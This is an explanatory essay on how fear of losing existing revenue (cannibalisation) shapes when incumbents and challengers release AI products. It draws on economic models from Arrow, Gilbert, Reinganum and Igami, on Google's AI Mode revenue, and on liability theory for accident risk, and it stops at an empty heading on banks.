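# How fear of losing existing revenue shapes which AI systems companies release

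## What cannibalisation is and why it matters for AI releases

In business, cannibalisation happens when a company's new product takes sales from its older one. The iPhone is the usual example. Apple launched it in 2007 while iPod sales were still growing, even though a phone that also played music gave people a good reason not to buy another iPod. In *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), the Harvard professor Clayton Christensen built a well-known theory around companies that hold back in this situation. NPR's *Can Google win the AI race without killing its cash cow?* (2026) summarises the dilemma by saying that a company puts its current profits at risk if it embraces a disruptive technology, but may risk its future if it leaves the technology to others.

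The theory is topical again because AI systems now do work that established companies already sell in other forms, such as finding information or reviewing contracts. If fear of losing those sales influences what companies release, it changes which AI systems the public gets, when, and from whom. A company with a lot to lose may withhold a useful product, but it may also be slower to release a dangerous one, so a delay is not always bad.

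A launch's effect on a company's revenue depends on how many buyers are new customers and how many switch from its old product. Suppose a company earns $10 a month from each customer of its old product and would earn $6 from each customer of the new one. Ten people buy the new product, and seven of them switch from the old one. The three new customers bring in $18 a month, but the seven who switch each pay $4 less than before, a loss of $28, so the company ends up $10 a month worse off. A company with no old product would earn $60 a month from the same ten people. The established company therefore has less incentive to launch, which economists call the replacement effect.

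Now suppose the seven customers were about to leave for a rival's AI product. The established company would have lost their $70 anyway, so it too gains the full $60 from the launch. This is the argument for pre-emption, which means launching early to stop a rival from taking the market. Much of the disagreement about any particular delay is about what managers thought customers like these would do.

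### Incumbents and challengers

An incumbent is a company that already earns substantial profit in the market a new AI system would enter, while a challenger earns little or none there. *The Incumbent's Curse?* (Chandy and Tellis, 2000) uses a slightly different definition, in which an incumbent is a company that made and sold the previous generation of the product. Under either definition, the same company can be an incumbent in one market and a challenger in a neighbouring one.

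Microsoft, for example, is an incumbent in office software, where businesses pay it for Word and Excel, but it is far behind in search. TechRadar's *Satya Nadella claims Google "makes more money on Windows than all of Microsoft"* put Google at 85% of searches and Microsoft's Bing at 3%. When Microsoft brought AI to Bing in early 2023, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, was optimistic about the financial gains. "I just have to earn one user at a time in incremental GM," he told the journalist Jon Fortt in Fortt Knox's *Microsoft's Satya Nadella on Why the AI Push is His Most Important Work*. GM is gross margin, the revenue left after direct costs. Nearly every user that an AI-powered Bing won would come from a competitor. Google could not expect the same gain from AI search, since most of the people who would use its version were already using Google.

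Incumbents can move quickly. Chandy and Tellis pointed out that incumbents know their customers better than newcomers do, have their customers' trust, and already have shops or sales channels. The "curse" in their title is the belief that incumbents rarely introduce radical new products. They found that the evidence for this belief consisted of anecdotes and scattered case studies of specialised products, and their own historical study of consumer durables and office products led them to doubt that it always holds.

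Deployment means making an AI system available to users or customers, rather than inventing or training it. The distinction matters because a company can be early at one and late at the other. Eight Google employees developed the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, in 2017, and Google staff were trying out an internal chatbot years before the public had one.

### Three kinds of revenue that AI puts at risk

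Search advertising is the largest and best documented case. A search company earns money mainly when people click on the ads beside its results. Its revenue is therefore the number of searches multiplied by the monetisation rate, the revenue earned per search. Google has added two AI features that could affect that rate. An AI Overview is an AI-written summary on an ordinary results page. AI Mode is a separate conversational interface that answers in place of the ordinary page and takes follow-up questions. Axios' *How Google plans to win the AI war* warns that people who get their answer directly may be less likely to click on an ad.

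Google's parent company, Alphabet, took in $127.58 billion in the third quarter of 2026, including $63.35 billion from search and related services, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). The number of searches was growing at its fastest rate in five years, but search revenue grew by 12%, down from the 17% that Pichai (2026) reported for the previous quarter in *Q2 2026 earnings call*. Google's chief business officer, Philipp Schindler, blamed the slowdown on "lower monetization we're seeing in AI mode". Landymore (2026), in *Google's Embrace of AI Is Backfiring Spectacularly*, took this as an admission that AI was damaging the ad business.

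That reading goes further than these numbers support. Landymore stressed that search advertising had dropped below half of Alphabet's revenue for the first time. But Alphabet's cloud business had doubled in a year, which would shrink search's share even if nothing were wrong with search. Google also gave several reasons for the slowdown, and Forrester (2026), in *Google Search Queries Hit A 5-Year High, And Search Revenue Didn’t Follow*, judged all but one of them temporary. The 17% quarter came while both AI features were already spreading. The figures show only that a search in AI Mode currently earns Google less than an ordinary search, so Google loses revenue when people move from one to the other.

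Software companies often charge business customers a monthly fee per seat, meaning each employee with an account. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, could reduce the number of seats customers need. For example, a business with 100 customer-support workers at $50 a seat would pay $5,000 a month. If an agent let 60 people handle the same work, the bill would fall to $3,000. A software company that supplied the agent itself would have to charge $2,000 a month for it to replace the lost revenue, plus enough to cover computing costs.

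Law firms, consultancies and outsourcing companies commonly bill by the hour. A contract review that takes ten hours at $400 an hour brings in $4,000. If an AI system cuts it to two hours, the same rate brings in $800. The firm can switch to a fixed fee and keep the savings, if its clients agree, or take on more work with the same staff, if it can find it. At these firms, deployment often begins with a decision about whether employees may use the tool on client work.

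Clicks, seats and hours have something in common. They are rough measures of human effort, and a good AI system saves effort.

### How the fear can show itself

"Fear" here means that managers expect a release to cost the company money it now earns. Outsiders can rarely observe this expectation, so they have to look for signs of it in what the company does.

The most obvious way for a company to protect existing revenue is to delay release, keeping a working product that employees already use from the public. It can also release a weaker or restricted version by capping daily use, leaving out the function that would make the old product unnecessary, or putting it behind a button that few people find. Or it can release the full system only where little revenue is at stake. A search company might use AI to answer questions about why the sky is blue, which few advertisers care about, but not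 searches for car insurance. It might also start in a country where it has few paying customers.

A high price has a similar effect and is simpler to apply. In the support-team example, a company that charges $2,000 a month for its agent has deployed it, and anyone can buy it. But customers save nothing on software, so many will keep the old arrangement.

Finally, a company can block outside AI systems by forbidding them in its terms of service, shutting them out technically, or charging them for access to the data that customers keep in its product. This protects the same revenue that cannibalisation would threaten, and it gives the company less reason to hurry with its own AI product. Strictly, though, it is not a defence against cannibalisation, because the sales would otherwise go to another company.

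The same fear can also lead a company to release sooner. In a working paper for the Marketing Science Institute, Chandy and co-authors advised people trying to move a dominant company towards a new technology to tell colleagues that it will make the existing product obsolete, rather than enhance it. They advised smaller companies to keep quiet about obsolescence, since such talk may prompt the dominant company to act. A fast release by a dominant company therefore does not prove that its managers were unworried about losing existing revenue.

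### Other reasons for a slow release

A company may hold back an AI product simply because it isn't good enough. Google's help page, *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, warns that the summaries "can and will make mistakes". A company may be waiting for a better model, or may decide that a certain kind of question is unsafe to answer.

Damage to reputation is closely related to quality, and is easy to confuse with cannibalisation because both involve revenue from the existing business. Cannibalisation reduces that revenue when the new product works and people like it, while reputational damage reduces it when the new product fails in public and customers stop trusting the old one as well.

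Legal exposure covers copyright, privacy, and liability for harmful answers. Companies with great market power also have to worry about antitrust law, which mostly doesn't restrain small ones. NPR reports that Google had nearly 90% of the US search market in 2020. A company in that position has to consider how a court would view a product that keeps people from clicking through to other websites.

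Computing cost was a prominent early concern. *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* (2026) cites a 2024 estimate that AI searches cost up to ten times as much to run as standard ones. That estimate is an upper figure and is now dated, but a company that handles billions of searches would notice even a much smaller gap. In February 2023, Fortune (2023) reported an analyst's view that Google faced both higher computing costs and uncertain revenue from chat. Both reduce the profit on each search, and outsiders cannot tell the two effects apart.

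The last rival explanation is organisational friction, which Chandy and Tellis distinguished from a smaller financial incentive. They described "filters", habits of attention that lead managers to screen out everything but current customers, and "routines", the procedures a company has tuned for making its current product. A company with strong filters might miss an opportunity even if no one had calculated what it would cost. Christensen's theory, as NPR explains it, includes both this kind of short-sightedness and the wish to protect profits, which is one reason people sometimes mean different things by the innovator's dilemma.

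A single behaviour can fit several of these explanations at once. Google places daily limits on the use of its Gemini 3 Pro model inside AI Mode, and says they may change with capacity, demand and the user's subscription. Such limits save computing, sell subscriptions, and incidentally keep some people on the ordinary results page. The same ambiguity applies to AI Overviews, which Google says it shows when its systems judge that AI would be especially helpful. If the summaries turned out to be rarer on searches that advertisers pay well for, the reason could be that Google was protecting its ads, or that people shopping for a product want a list of shops.

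An episode from autumn 2026 shows how quickly observers infer a motive when a company gives none. Google told investors on 28 October that AI Mode searches earn less than ordinary ones, and Alphabet's shares fell 12.6% the next day. On 30 October one user posted that the AI Mode button had vanished from his browser. According to *Is AI Mode doomed?* (Rijo, 2026), a specialist site reported the sighting but could not reproduce it, others repeated it as fact, and one headline linked it to the fall in the shares. Google gave no explanation. It had been moving the button around for more than a year, and that week it extended AI Mode ads to ten more countries. The reported disappearance is consistent with either a retreat to protect revenue or a routine test.

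The explanations are easier to tell apart over time, or when two companies face the same technology.

| Reason for holding back | Would it hold back a challenger too? | What should end it |
|---|---|---|
| Lost revenue | Hardly | The new product earns as much as the old one, or rivals are taking the customers anyway |
| Poor quality | Yes | A better model |
| Reputation | Less, as it has less of a name to lose | Rarer errors, or a public that has grown used to them |
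| Legal and antitrust exposure | Copyright and liability, yes; antitrust, mostly not | A court ruling, a licence or a settlement |
| Computing cost | Yes | Cheaper chips or smaller models |
| Organisational friction | Less, if the company is young | New managers or a reorganisation |

Even so, a rival's launch makes the test inconclusive. It threatens to take the incumbent's customers, gets the public used to AI mistakes, and helps impatient managers get past the committees, all at about the same time. If the incumbent releases its own product soon afterwards, any of these effects could be the reason.

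Each kind of evidence answers part of this question. An economist can build a model in which lost revenue is the only motive and work out when it should hold a company back, but not whether any real company behaves that way. An experimenter can vary how much participants stand to lose and keep everything else the same, but the stakes are small and participants have no brand or legal department to consider. One company's long record supplies dates, so a reader can check whether a release followed a better model, cheaper computing or a competitor's launch, though these often came close together. Prices and executives' remarks show where a company makes its money, but they are weaker evidence of motive, because an executive who delays a product would usually rather cite safety than profit margins. Comparing incumbents with challengers rules out causes that affect both, such as immature technology,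 but not reputation, antitrust and bureaucracy, which, like lost revenue, affect big companies more. The leading AI developers come closest to a before-and-after test, since several went from almost no revenue to billions of dollars within a few years. But their models also became far more capable over those years, which is a reason to be more cautious about releasing them regardless of revenue.

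## Economic models of why an incumbent holds a product back

Suppose a company's service will earn $100 million, counting all future profit in today's money. The company could replace it with an AI version that would earn $120 million and cost $30 million to launch. If a rival launches an AI version first, the old service will earn only $40 million, and the rival will earn $60 million before paying the same launch cost. The AI version works, and the managers know all these figures and care only about profit. The example simplifies real companies to make the effect of existing revenue easy to see.

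### An incumbent with no rivals

Suppose a company earns $100 million from its existing service, and an AI version that would replace it would earn $120 million but cost $30 million to launch. If no rival could ever enter, the company would wait, because launching would leave it with $90 million instead of $100 million. The AI version would add only $20 million to its earnings before the launch cost, since the other $100 million replaces profit it already has. A newcomer with no old service and the same market to itself would launch at once, because it would gain the full $90 million.

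According to Gilbert's *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (2006), a survey of research on competition and innovation, the economist Kenneth Arrow made this argument in 1962 and Jean Tirole later named it the replacement effect. Arrow compared what a monopolist, safe from all competition, and an inventor in a competitive industry would each gain from an invention that makes an existing product cheaper to produce. If the monopolist's profit is P before the invention and P′ after it, the monopolist gains P′ − P. If the invention is so good that the old method can no longer compete, which Arrow called a drastic innovation, the inventor in the competitive industry can charge what a monopolist would and gains the whole of P′. The difference between the two gains is P, the monopolist's old profit.

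Smaller inventions are harder to compare, because an outside inventor who charges too much will drive producers back to the old method. Arrow showed that a monopolist still gains less from them than an outside inventor would. Suppose an invention cuts the cost of a product from $50 to $40 a unit, and buyers take 100 units minus one for every dollar of the price. A competitive industry sells 50 units at $50, so an inventor who licenses the method for just under $10 a unit collects about $500. A monopolist would charge $75 before the invention and earn $625, then charge $70 after it and earn $900, a gain of only $275. Monopolists keep prices up by selling fewer units, so a saving on each unit is worth less to them.

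The argument is more complicated when a new product does not make the old one useless. A company that owns both can sell each to the customers who will pay most for it, and Gilbert describes a 1998 model by Greenstein and Ramey in which a monopolist gains more from a new product than a newcomer would. If the company in the example could earn 135 by selling the old service and the AI version side by side, it would have 105 left after launch costs and would launch even without a rival. The replacement effect is strongest when the new product makes the old one obsolete. A software company therefore has little to fear from an AI feature that helps each employee write faster, and much more to fear from an agent that removes the need for the employee's software license.

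If cheaper computing reduced the launch cost in the example to less than 20, the incumbent would launch even without a competitive threat. A newcomer with the market to itself would have launched at any cost below 120. Where costs keep falling, the replacement effect therefore usually delays a launch rather than preventing it permanently.

### When a rival may launch first

Richard Gilbert, who wrote the survey, had reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Arrow's in a 1982 article with David Newbery. In their model, a monopolist and a newcomer bid for the patent on a new technology, and the higher bidder is certain to get it. In the example, the newcomer would earn 60 and pay 30 to launch, so it will bid no more than 30. The incumbent has 90 if it wins the auction and launches, and keeps 40 if it loses, so it can bid up to 50 and wins.

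The general condition is that monopoly profit must exceed the joint profit of the two rivals. If M is what the incumbent earns with the new technology and no rival, I is what it earns once a rival has entered, and R is what the rival earns, the incumbent outbids the rival when

M > I + R, or equivalently M − I > R.

In the second version, the left side is what the incumbent stands to lose and the right side is what the rival stands to gain. The example meets the condition, since 120 is more than 40 + 60. Launch costs don't affect the condition because whichever company launches pays them. Two companies selling similar products will normally meet it, because competition between them lowers prices and passes some of the profit to customers. The condition can fail if the rival reaches customers the incumbent could never have served. If the rival stood to earn 100 instead of 60, it could bid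 up to 70 and would outbid the incumbent.

However, an incumbent that wins the auction would do better not to use the patent, because it earns 100 by keeping rivals out and selling the old service, but only 90 by launching the new one. An incumbent can therefore pre-empt a rival without releasing anything new.

No single patent covers AI search or AI contract review, so an incumbent that wants to pre-empt rivals in these markets generally has to launch. Suppose waiting is worth 100 to the incumbent if no rival launches and 40 if one does, while launching is worth 90, provided it keeps the rival out. If p is the probability that a rival launches while the incumbent waits, waiting is worth 100 − 60p on average, so the incumbent launches once p exceeds one sixth. In general, this threshold is the loss from launching unnecessarily (here 10) divided by the loss from waiting when a rival launches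 (here 60).

The threshold of one sixth is low, so fear of lost revenue does not hold this incumbent back for long. But the threshold is sensitive to the figures used.

| Change to the example | Value of launching | Value of waiting | Launches if the chance of entry exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 100 − 60p | 17% |
| The AI version would earn only 95 | 65 | 100 − 60p | 58% |
| Loyal customers leave the incumbent with 80 after a rival's launch | 90 | 100 − 20p | 50% |
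| The incumbent can copy a rival quickly and end up with 70 after costs | 90 | 100 − 30p | 33% |
| The rival is just as likely to enter after the incumbent launches, cutting its AI earnings to 85 | 90 − 35p | 100 − 60p | 40% |
| The same, but cutting its AI earnings to 70 | 90 − 50p | 100 − 60p | Never |

If an AI version earns less than the old service, as Google says AI Mode searches currently do, the incumbent's threshold for releasing it is much higher. Customer loyalty also raises the threshold, because the trust that helps an incumbent sell a new product also means it loses less by releasing late.

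The bottom row is the one I would expect most people to get wrong on intuition alone, so it needs spelling out.

Subtracting the launch cost from 70 leaves 40, which the incumbent would have kept by waiting, so it gains nothing by launching even if a rival is certain to come. The argument that "someone else will do it anyway" justifies a launch only if launching early saves more profit than the launch costs.

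Gilbert listed the assumptions behind the 1982 result, and several look weak for AI. One is that the patent is the only way into the market. If there are several ways in, the incumbent has to block all of them to keep a newcomer out. In the auction, keeping every rival out is worth 60 to the incumbent, and each patent costs it at least 30. With two patents for sale it breaks even at best, and with three it would lose money by buying them all, so it stops trying to keep rivals out.

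Another assumption is that the market has only one incumbent. Gilbert cites John Vickers, who found that when several incumbents compete, a newcomer will outbid each of them for a small improvement. An incumbent that pays to keep a newcomer out also protects its competitors' profits, so each would rather another incumbent paid.

An incumbent might also make a deal with a newcomer. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, argued that if companies can transfer patents, newcomers that are better at research always win the patent race. The two sides would earn less as competitors than together, so the winner can sell or license its patent to the incumbent and they can share the extra profit. An incumbent that expects such a deal has less reason to launch early, although a competition authority may block the deal.

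### When nobody knows how long development will take

In 1983 Jennifer Reinganum challenged the assumption that the highest bidder is certain to win. In her model, a company that spends more on research is more likely to succeed in any given month, but never certain to. The incumbent keeps earning its old profit until some company succeeds, so if it spends a little less on research, it can expect that profit to last a little longer. A newcomer lacks this reason to spend less because it has no existing profit to prolong.

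Let V be the value of succeeding today and W the value of still being in the race. Each company increases its research until the extra chance of success, multiplied by V − W, is worth only what the extra research costs. The incumbent's W includes the profit it earns in the meantime, so its V − W is smaller and it does less research.

To put the example in this form, suppose the old service's 100 is the present value of an income of 10 a year forever, at an interest rate of 10%. Suppose also that each company is working at a pace that would bring success in five years on average if it were alone, and that the innovation is drastic, so the winner gets 90 (120 less the launch cost of 30) and the loser gets nothing. Leaving aside research spending, which is the same for both, being in the race is worth 56 to the incumbent and 36 to the newcomer. The incumbent would therefore gain 34 from immediate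 success and the newcomer 54. The difference of 20 is the present value of the old service's expected income before the race ends.

With the original figures, in which a beaten incumbent keeps 40 and a successful newcomer earns 60, who gains more from immediate success depends on how long development would otherwise take. If each company alone would need ten years on average, the incumbent would gain about 13 from immediate success and the newcomer 20. At five years, both would gain 18. At two years, the incumbent would gain about 22 and the newcomer 16. An incumbent can therefore reasonably take its time while a technology looks distant and hurry when it looks close, even if its managers and culture stay the same.

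In Gilbert's reading of the dispute, Reinganum's result holds for drastic innovations and some lesser ones, but the motive to pre-empt rivals can return when the old technology remains a close substitute for the new one. Gilbert and Newbery also replied to Reinganum in 1984 that an incumbent may still keep rivals out if it can commit to a level of research before they do.

In Etro's *Innovation by Leaders*, if the incumbent commits first and anyone may join the race, "the Arrow effect disappears". The incumbent is no longer held back by the prospect of replacing its own profit, and it invests more than any outsider. Newcomers keep joining until another one would lose money, so if the incumbent does less research, others do more, and holding back no longer prolongs its old profit. An incumbent AI company surrounded by well-funded start-ups may be in roughly this position.

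In Reinganum's model, a company's chance of success depends only on what it is spending now. Gilbert describes a later model by Ulrich Doraszelski in which it also depends on past research. A company that is ahead may then rely on what it already knows and spend less, while those behind spend more to catch up. To an outsider, the leader's lower spending could look like fear of cannibalisation, even if the leader had no old product to protect.

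These are all mainly models of invention, but an incumbent may already have a working AI product that it has not deployed. Such a company doesn't need to worry about how long its research will take, so it can keep earning from the old service and launch when a rival appears (the fourth row of the table). It can wait longer if it is better prepared to respond.

### Delay without a calculation

The models so far assume that managers know what they would gain and lose. Christensen offered an explanation that doesn't depend on this assumption. He studied makers of hard disk drives because a friend had pointed out that geneticists study fruit flies, whose generations pass quickly. Disk drives were the closest equivalent in business, with new generations of products and companies every few years.

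As Danneels (2004) summarises the theory, a disruptive technology at first serves mainstream customers worse than the established one but eventually displaces it, and the newcomers that backed the new technology displace the incumbents. Christensen argued that this happens because good managers listen to their best customers and invest where margins are highest. Those customers do not want the inferior product, and the few people who want it pay little. Managers therefore have sensible reasons to turn it down, but by the time it is good enough for everyone, newcomers have a lead.

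One of Christensen's cases was Seagate, a leading maker of 5.25-inch drives for desktop computers. Its engineers built working 3.5-inch drives in the mid-1980s, but its main customers wanted more storage than the smaller drives could yet offer. Seagate put the project aside, and newer companies built up the market. Christensen thought that fear of cannibalisation could become self-fulfilling in this way. The small drives sold first to makers of portable computers, so they took few sales from the larger drives. If a company waited until small drives entered the desktop market, its own version would mostly replace sales of its larger drives.

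In the running example, a manager at such a company might never see the figure of 120. The first-year plan could show an AI service earning 5 from unfamiliar customers and an upgrade earning 15 from familiar ones, so the company would assign its engineers to the upgrade. It might hold the AI service back even if a rival were almost certain to enter, whereas a company that had done the calculation would launch. Telling managers about the threat might not help much if the budget process still favoured the upgrade.

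Critics have questioned whether the theory applies beyond the cases that inspired it. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* noted that Christensen's initial research relied mainly on disk drives, and that academics had "seldom tested" whether the theory was valid in general. Danneels asked what makes a technology disruptive, whether anyone can use the theory to make predictions, and how to explain the incumbents that succeed. He also questioned its implications for listening to customers and for setting up a separate company for the new technology. More than two decades later, Konno (2026) closely examined 149 documents on the subject and still needed to propose a new definition.

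It can be hard to tell whether an AI product is disruptive in Christensen's sense. An AI search tool may answer some questions better than an established search engine's results page but make up answers to others. Whether it counts as disruptive depends on which questions mainstream customers care about, and that may be clear only afterwards. If the tool was better for most people from the start, it could still ruin an incumbent, but not in the way Christensen described.

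### A test on disk-drive makers

Igami (2017), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, measured how much cannibalisation delayed incumbents in the hard disk drive industry, which Christensen had also studied. The data cover 1981 to 1998, when 3.5-inch drives replaced 5.25-inch drives in desktop computers. Igami separates the effect of cannibalisation from the motive to pre-empt rivals and from differences in launch costs, and estimates that cannibalisation explains at least 57% of the gap between incumbents and newcomers in adopting the smaller drives.

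An earlier draft of *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami, 2013) describes the method in detail. The data came from an annual industry report on the world's disk drive makers, including companies that had announced a drive but not yet shipped one. Over four changes of disk size, only about half the incumbents adopted the next size, and those that did were about two years behind the newcomers. Igami focused on the change from 5.25 to 3.5 inches because drives of both sizes competed for the same place in the same computers.

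Igami first estimated from prices and sales how readily buyers switched between the two sizes, then worked out production costs and the profit each kind of company would earn with any given number of competitors. Igami then modelled the companies' yearly decisions. A maker of old drives could leave the industry, carry on as before, or pay a one-off cost to add the new drives. A potential newcomer could pay its own one-off cost to enter, or give up. Companies in the model looked ahead and took their rivals' likely moves into account. Igami estimated the one-off costs by finding the values that made the companies' recorded decisions most likely.

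Igami used the fitted model to simulate the industry's history again, removing one force at a time. The gap in the table is the share of newcomers that had adopted the new drives minus the share of incumbents that had, averaged over the first half of the period.

| Simulation in the 2013 draft | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All three forces present | 10.32 |
| No cannibalisation | 5.27 |
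| No pre-emption | 16.45 |
| Equal launch costs | 51.73 |

To remove cannibalisation, Igami split each incumbent into a division that sold old drives and an independent venture that could launch new ones without counting the lost sales. The gap fell from 10.32 to 5.27, a drop of 49%, although the draft reports 51%. Both figures are lower than the published 57%.

Removing pre-emption widened the gap by 59%, which implies that the threat of rivals had been speeding up incumbents' adoption. The timing of their decisions also suggests this. In the fitted model, the yearly chance that an incumbent would adopt rose to 37% just before demand took off in 1988, then dropped to 1%. By then about a dozen companies were making the new drives, and it was no longer profitable for another to start. An incumbent that delays for fear of cannibalisation can therefore end up never entering, if it waits until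 the market is full.

The estimated cost of launching was lower for incumbents (1.99) than for newcomers (4.60), which might surprise Christensen's readers, who could expect incumbents to find it harder to change. Igami concluded that some of what researchers had called organisational inertia could be cannibalisation instead. The two costs are not fully comparable, because the newcomer's figure also covers entering the industry, and a newcomer could recover 4.00 by selling up. On one reading, that leaves only 0.60 as the cost of the innovation itself, in which case newcomers may have been the better innovators.

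The independent venture in the simulation resembles the separate company whose merits Danneels questioned. Such a company might launch sooner because its managers do not have to count the parent's lost sales. But the parent's shareholders still bear that loss, so they may not want the venture's managers to be free to ignore it.

The percentage may be inaccurate even for disk drives. Igami inferred motives from decisions and profits, and assumed that every company foresaw demand and production costs perfectly. Some of the delay he attributed to cannibalisation may therefore have come from companies failing to foresee the market, as in Christensen's account. The potential newcomers had all announced a product, so they were probably keener to enter than newcomers in general. The model also had about five incumbents making both sizes at the peak, but the actual number was seven.

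### Why the estimate may not carry over to AI

Disk-drive makers knew roughly what was coming because the industry shared a technical roadmap, but a search company in 2022 could not know how good AI answers would become or what advertisers would pay to appear beside them. In the example, its managers would not know whether the 120 was really 60 or 300. Even a company with no existing revenue to lose might sensibly wait to find out, so a delay under such uncertainty is weaker evidence that the company feared cannibalisation.

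A manufacturer earned money from 3.5-inch disk drives in the same way as from the drives they replaced, by selling them to computer makers. These buyers cared mainly about price and capacity, and the manufacturer could tell from past sales how readily they switched. An AI agent that replaces per-user software licenses may need a new pricing model. Until the seller chooses one, it cannot learn much from past sales about how much revenue the agent will replace.

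The number of incumbents also matters. Igami's model started with 11, so a company that held back could expect others to sell the new drives to its customers. A company with most of a market, such as Google in search, has more existing profit to replace if it launches and more to lose if a rival launches first. For such a company, the share of delay due to cannibalisation could be higher or lower than 57%, and it isn't possible to tell which from the disk-drive data.

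Entry is easier in many AI markets too. A new drive maker had to find a workable design, build assembly lines and learn to produce in volume, whereas a start-up that wants to sell AI contract review can rent a model from a developer. The greater threat of entry should push incumbents to launch, but easier entry also makes an early launch less likely to keep rivals out. Igami's model also leaves out the chance that a new product causes an accident and damages the company's other business.

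The biggest difference may be that an AI company can release a product to only some of its customers, whereas a drive maker either shipped the new size or did not. Suppose 90 of the incumbent's 100 comes from customers who show no sign of leaving, and 10 from customers who are eager to try a rival. The incumbent could offer the AI version only to the second group and leave the 90 untouched. A study based only on launch dates would count this company as an early adopter.

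## Models of why a company with less to lose takes more risk

The models described so far leave out accidents, such as an AI product giving dangerous advice or leaking customers' data. A company with no other products has less to lose from an accident, so it may reasonably release a system that an incumbent would hold back.

### A release threshold

Whether a company should release a product now depends on four amounts of future profit, given here in millions of dollars. A release that works earns a gain, G, but cannibalises C of the company's existing profit. An accident wipes out that gain and also destroys the company's franchise value, F, which is the future profit from its existing business that depends on its good standing. Waiting avoids the accident but loses L to rivals. If q is the probability of an accident, releasing is worth (1 − q)(G − C) − qF on average, and waiting is worth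 −L. Releasing is therefore the better choice when

q < (G − C + L) / (G − C + F).

The right-hand side is the highest risk of an accident that the company will accept.

| Company | G | C | F | L | Highest risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Incumbent | 10 | 0 | 90 | 0 | 10% |
| Incumbent that would cannibalise its own sales | 10 | 5 | 90 | 0 | 5.3% |
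| The same incumbent when rivals are taking its customers | 10 | 5 | 90 | 30 | 37% |

The challenger accepts any accident risk below 100%, because an accident would leave it no worse off than when it started. Real challengers usually have something to lose, such as their investors' cash, and a franchise value of just 10 would lower that limit to 50%.

When C and L are zero, the limit is G / (G + F), the gain as a share of the company's value after a successful release. A company will therefore accept a 1% chance of ruin only for a product that adds at least about 1% to its value. A feature worth $100 million might be most of a start-up's value but a tiny fraction of Alphabet's, so Alphabet should insist on a much safer version.

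It is hard for an outsider to tell whether an incumbent is withholding a product to avoid cannibalisation or out of caution about accidents. An incumbent with a franchise value of 180 and no cannibalisation has the same 5.3% limit on risk as one with a franchise value of 90 that would lose 5 in existing profit. Both would withhold a product with a 7% risk and release it once the risk fell to 4%.

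The difference shows only when a product is very safe. At zero risk, the franchise value no longer matters, and the company releases the product if G + L is greater than C. If the product would cannibalise 12 and no rival threatened, the company would withhold it however safe it was. So if a company still withholds a product after rivals have sold similar ones for years without a serious accident, it probably has some reason other than fear of accidents, though not necessarily cannibalisation.

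Competition from rivals can lead an incumbent to accept more risk, even when it would lose little by waiting. In the example, a loss of only 4.5 from waiting would cancel the effect of cannibalisation and bring the limit back to 10%. If the incumbent would lose the whole 90 by waiting, it would accept any risk, just as the challenger does. Strong rivals may also reduce the franchise value, because customers who can easily leave are worth less. If the franchise value F is 40 and the loss from waiting L is still 30, the limit is 78%.

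### Harm to people outside the company

These limits are based only on the company's own profit. For society as a whole, the relevant quantities are the total benefit of a working release and the total damage from an accident, whoever they affect. Cannibalised revenue is not a social loss, because customers keep the money they no longer spend on the old product. L is not one either, because rivals gain what the incumbent loses.

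If a working release is worth 20 to everyone together and an accident costs them D in total, the release is worthwhile when the probability of an accident, q, is below 20 / (20 + D). The table compares this limit with the limits the companies set for themselves.

| Company and its own limit | Accident costs 20 (social limit 50%) | Accident costs 180 (social limit 10%) | Accident costs 1,980 (social limit 1%) |
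|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger, 100% | Too risky | Too risky | Too risky |
| Incumbent, 10% | Too timid | Right | Too risky |
| Incumbent with cannibalisation, 5.3% | Too timid | Too timid | Too risky |
| Threatened incumbent, 37% | Too timid | Too risky | Too risky |

Fear of losing revenue therefore does harm when accidents are minor, but it does some good when they could seriously hurt outsiders, because it brings the incumbent's limit closer to the right one.

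A threatened incumbent is especially worrying because it is under most pressure to release when a rival already sells something similar, and by then the public gains less from a second version. If the incumbent's release were worth only 5 to society and an accident would do 180 in harm, the highest chance of an accident that society should accept would be 2.7%, but the incumbent would still accept 37%.

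### Companies that cannot pay for the harm they cause

The law can make companies count harm to outsiders by holding them liable for it, but a court cannot collect more than a company has. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) shows that a party with $30,000 therefore treats an accident that makes it liable for $100,000 exactly as it would treat one with a liability of $30,000. He gives the example of an electric utility with assets of $100 million that is considering a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in damage. The utility may build the plant when it shouldn't, and may spend too little on making it safe.

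How much care a company takes depends on the liability rule. Suppose an AI company can spend $1 million on testing that cuts the chance of a $500 million accident from 2% to 1%. The testing saves the public $5 million on average, so the company ought to do it. But under strict liability, where a company must pay for any harm it causes, a company with only $60 million will skip the tests, because they reduce its own expected payment by just $600,000.

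Under a negligence rule, a company that takes proper care owes nothing even if an accident happens. Testing therefore eliminates the company's whole expected payment of $1.2 million, which is more than the tests cost. Shavell proved that, in general, a negligence rule can lead a company to take proper care even when its assets are smaller than the harm it could do. The rule doesn't help with the poorest companies, and one with $40 million would skip the tests under either rule.

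A rich incumbent is also judgment-proof if the accident is large enough, because once the damage exceeds everything it owns, any further damage costs it nothing. Franchise value therefore gives a company good reason to avoid releasing an embarrassing chatbot, but much too little reason to avoid a catastrophe, relative to the harm.

Shavell considered several remedies, including compulsory insurance, minimum assets, safety regulation and criminal penalties. Insurance works well if the insurer can see how careful a company is and charge it accordingly. If the insurer can't, a fully insured company may take less care than an uninsured one, which risks losing its assets. Shavell thought insurers would find it easier to check for safety devices than to judge how well a utility trains its staff. Insurers may find the safety training of an AI model similarly hard to judge.

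A minimum-assets rule has a different drawback. It shuts out companies with few assets, including some that should be in the market, as Shavell (2005) also noted in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*. The 1986 article gave the example of a chemical plant that could do several million dollars of damage but, because accidents are rare, would do only about $100,000 on average. A company able and willing to pay that $100,000 should be allowed to operate. In AI markets, such a rule would also favour incumbents.

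### Evidence from banks

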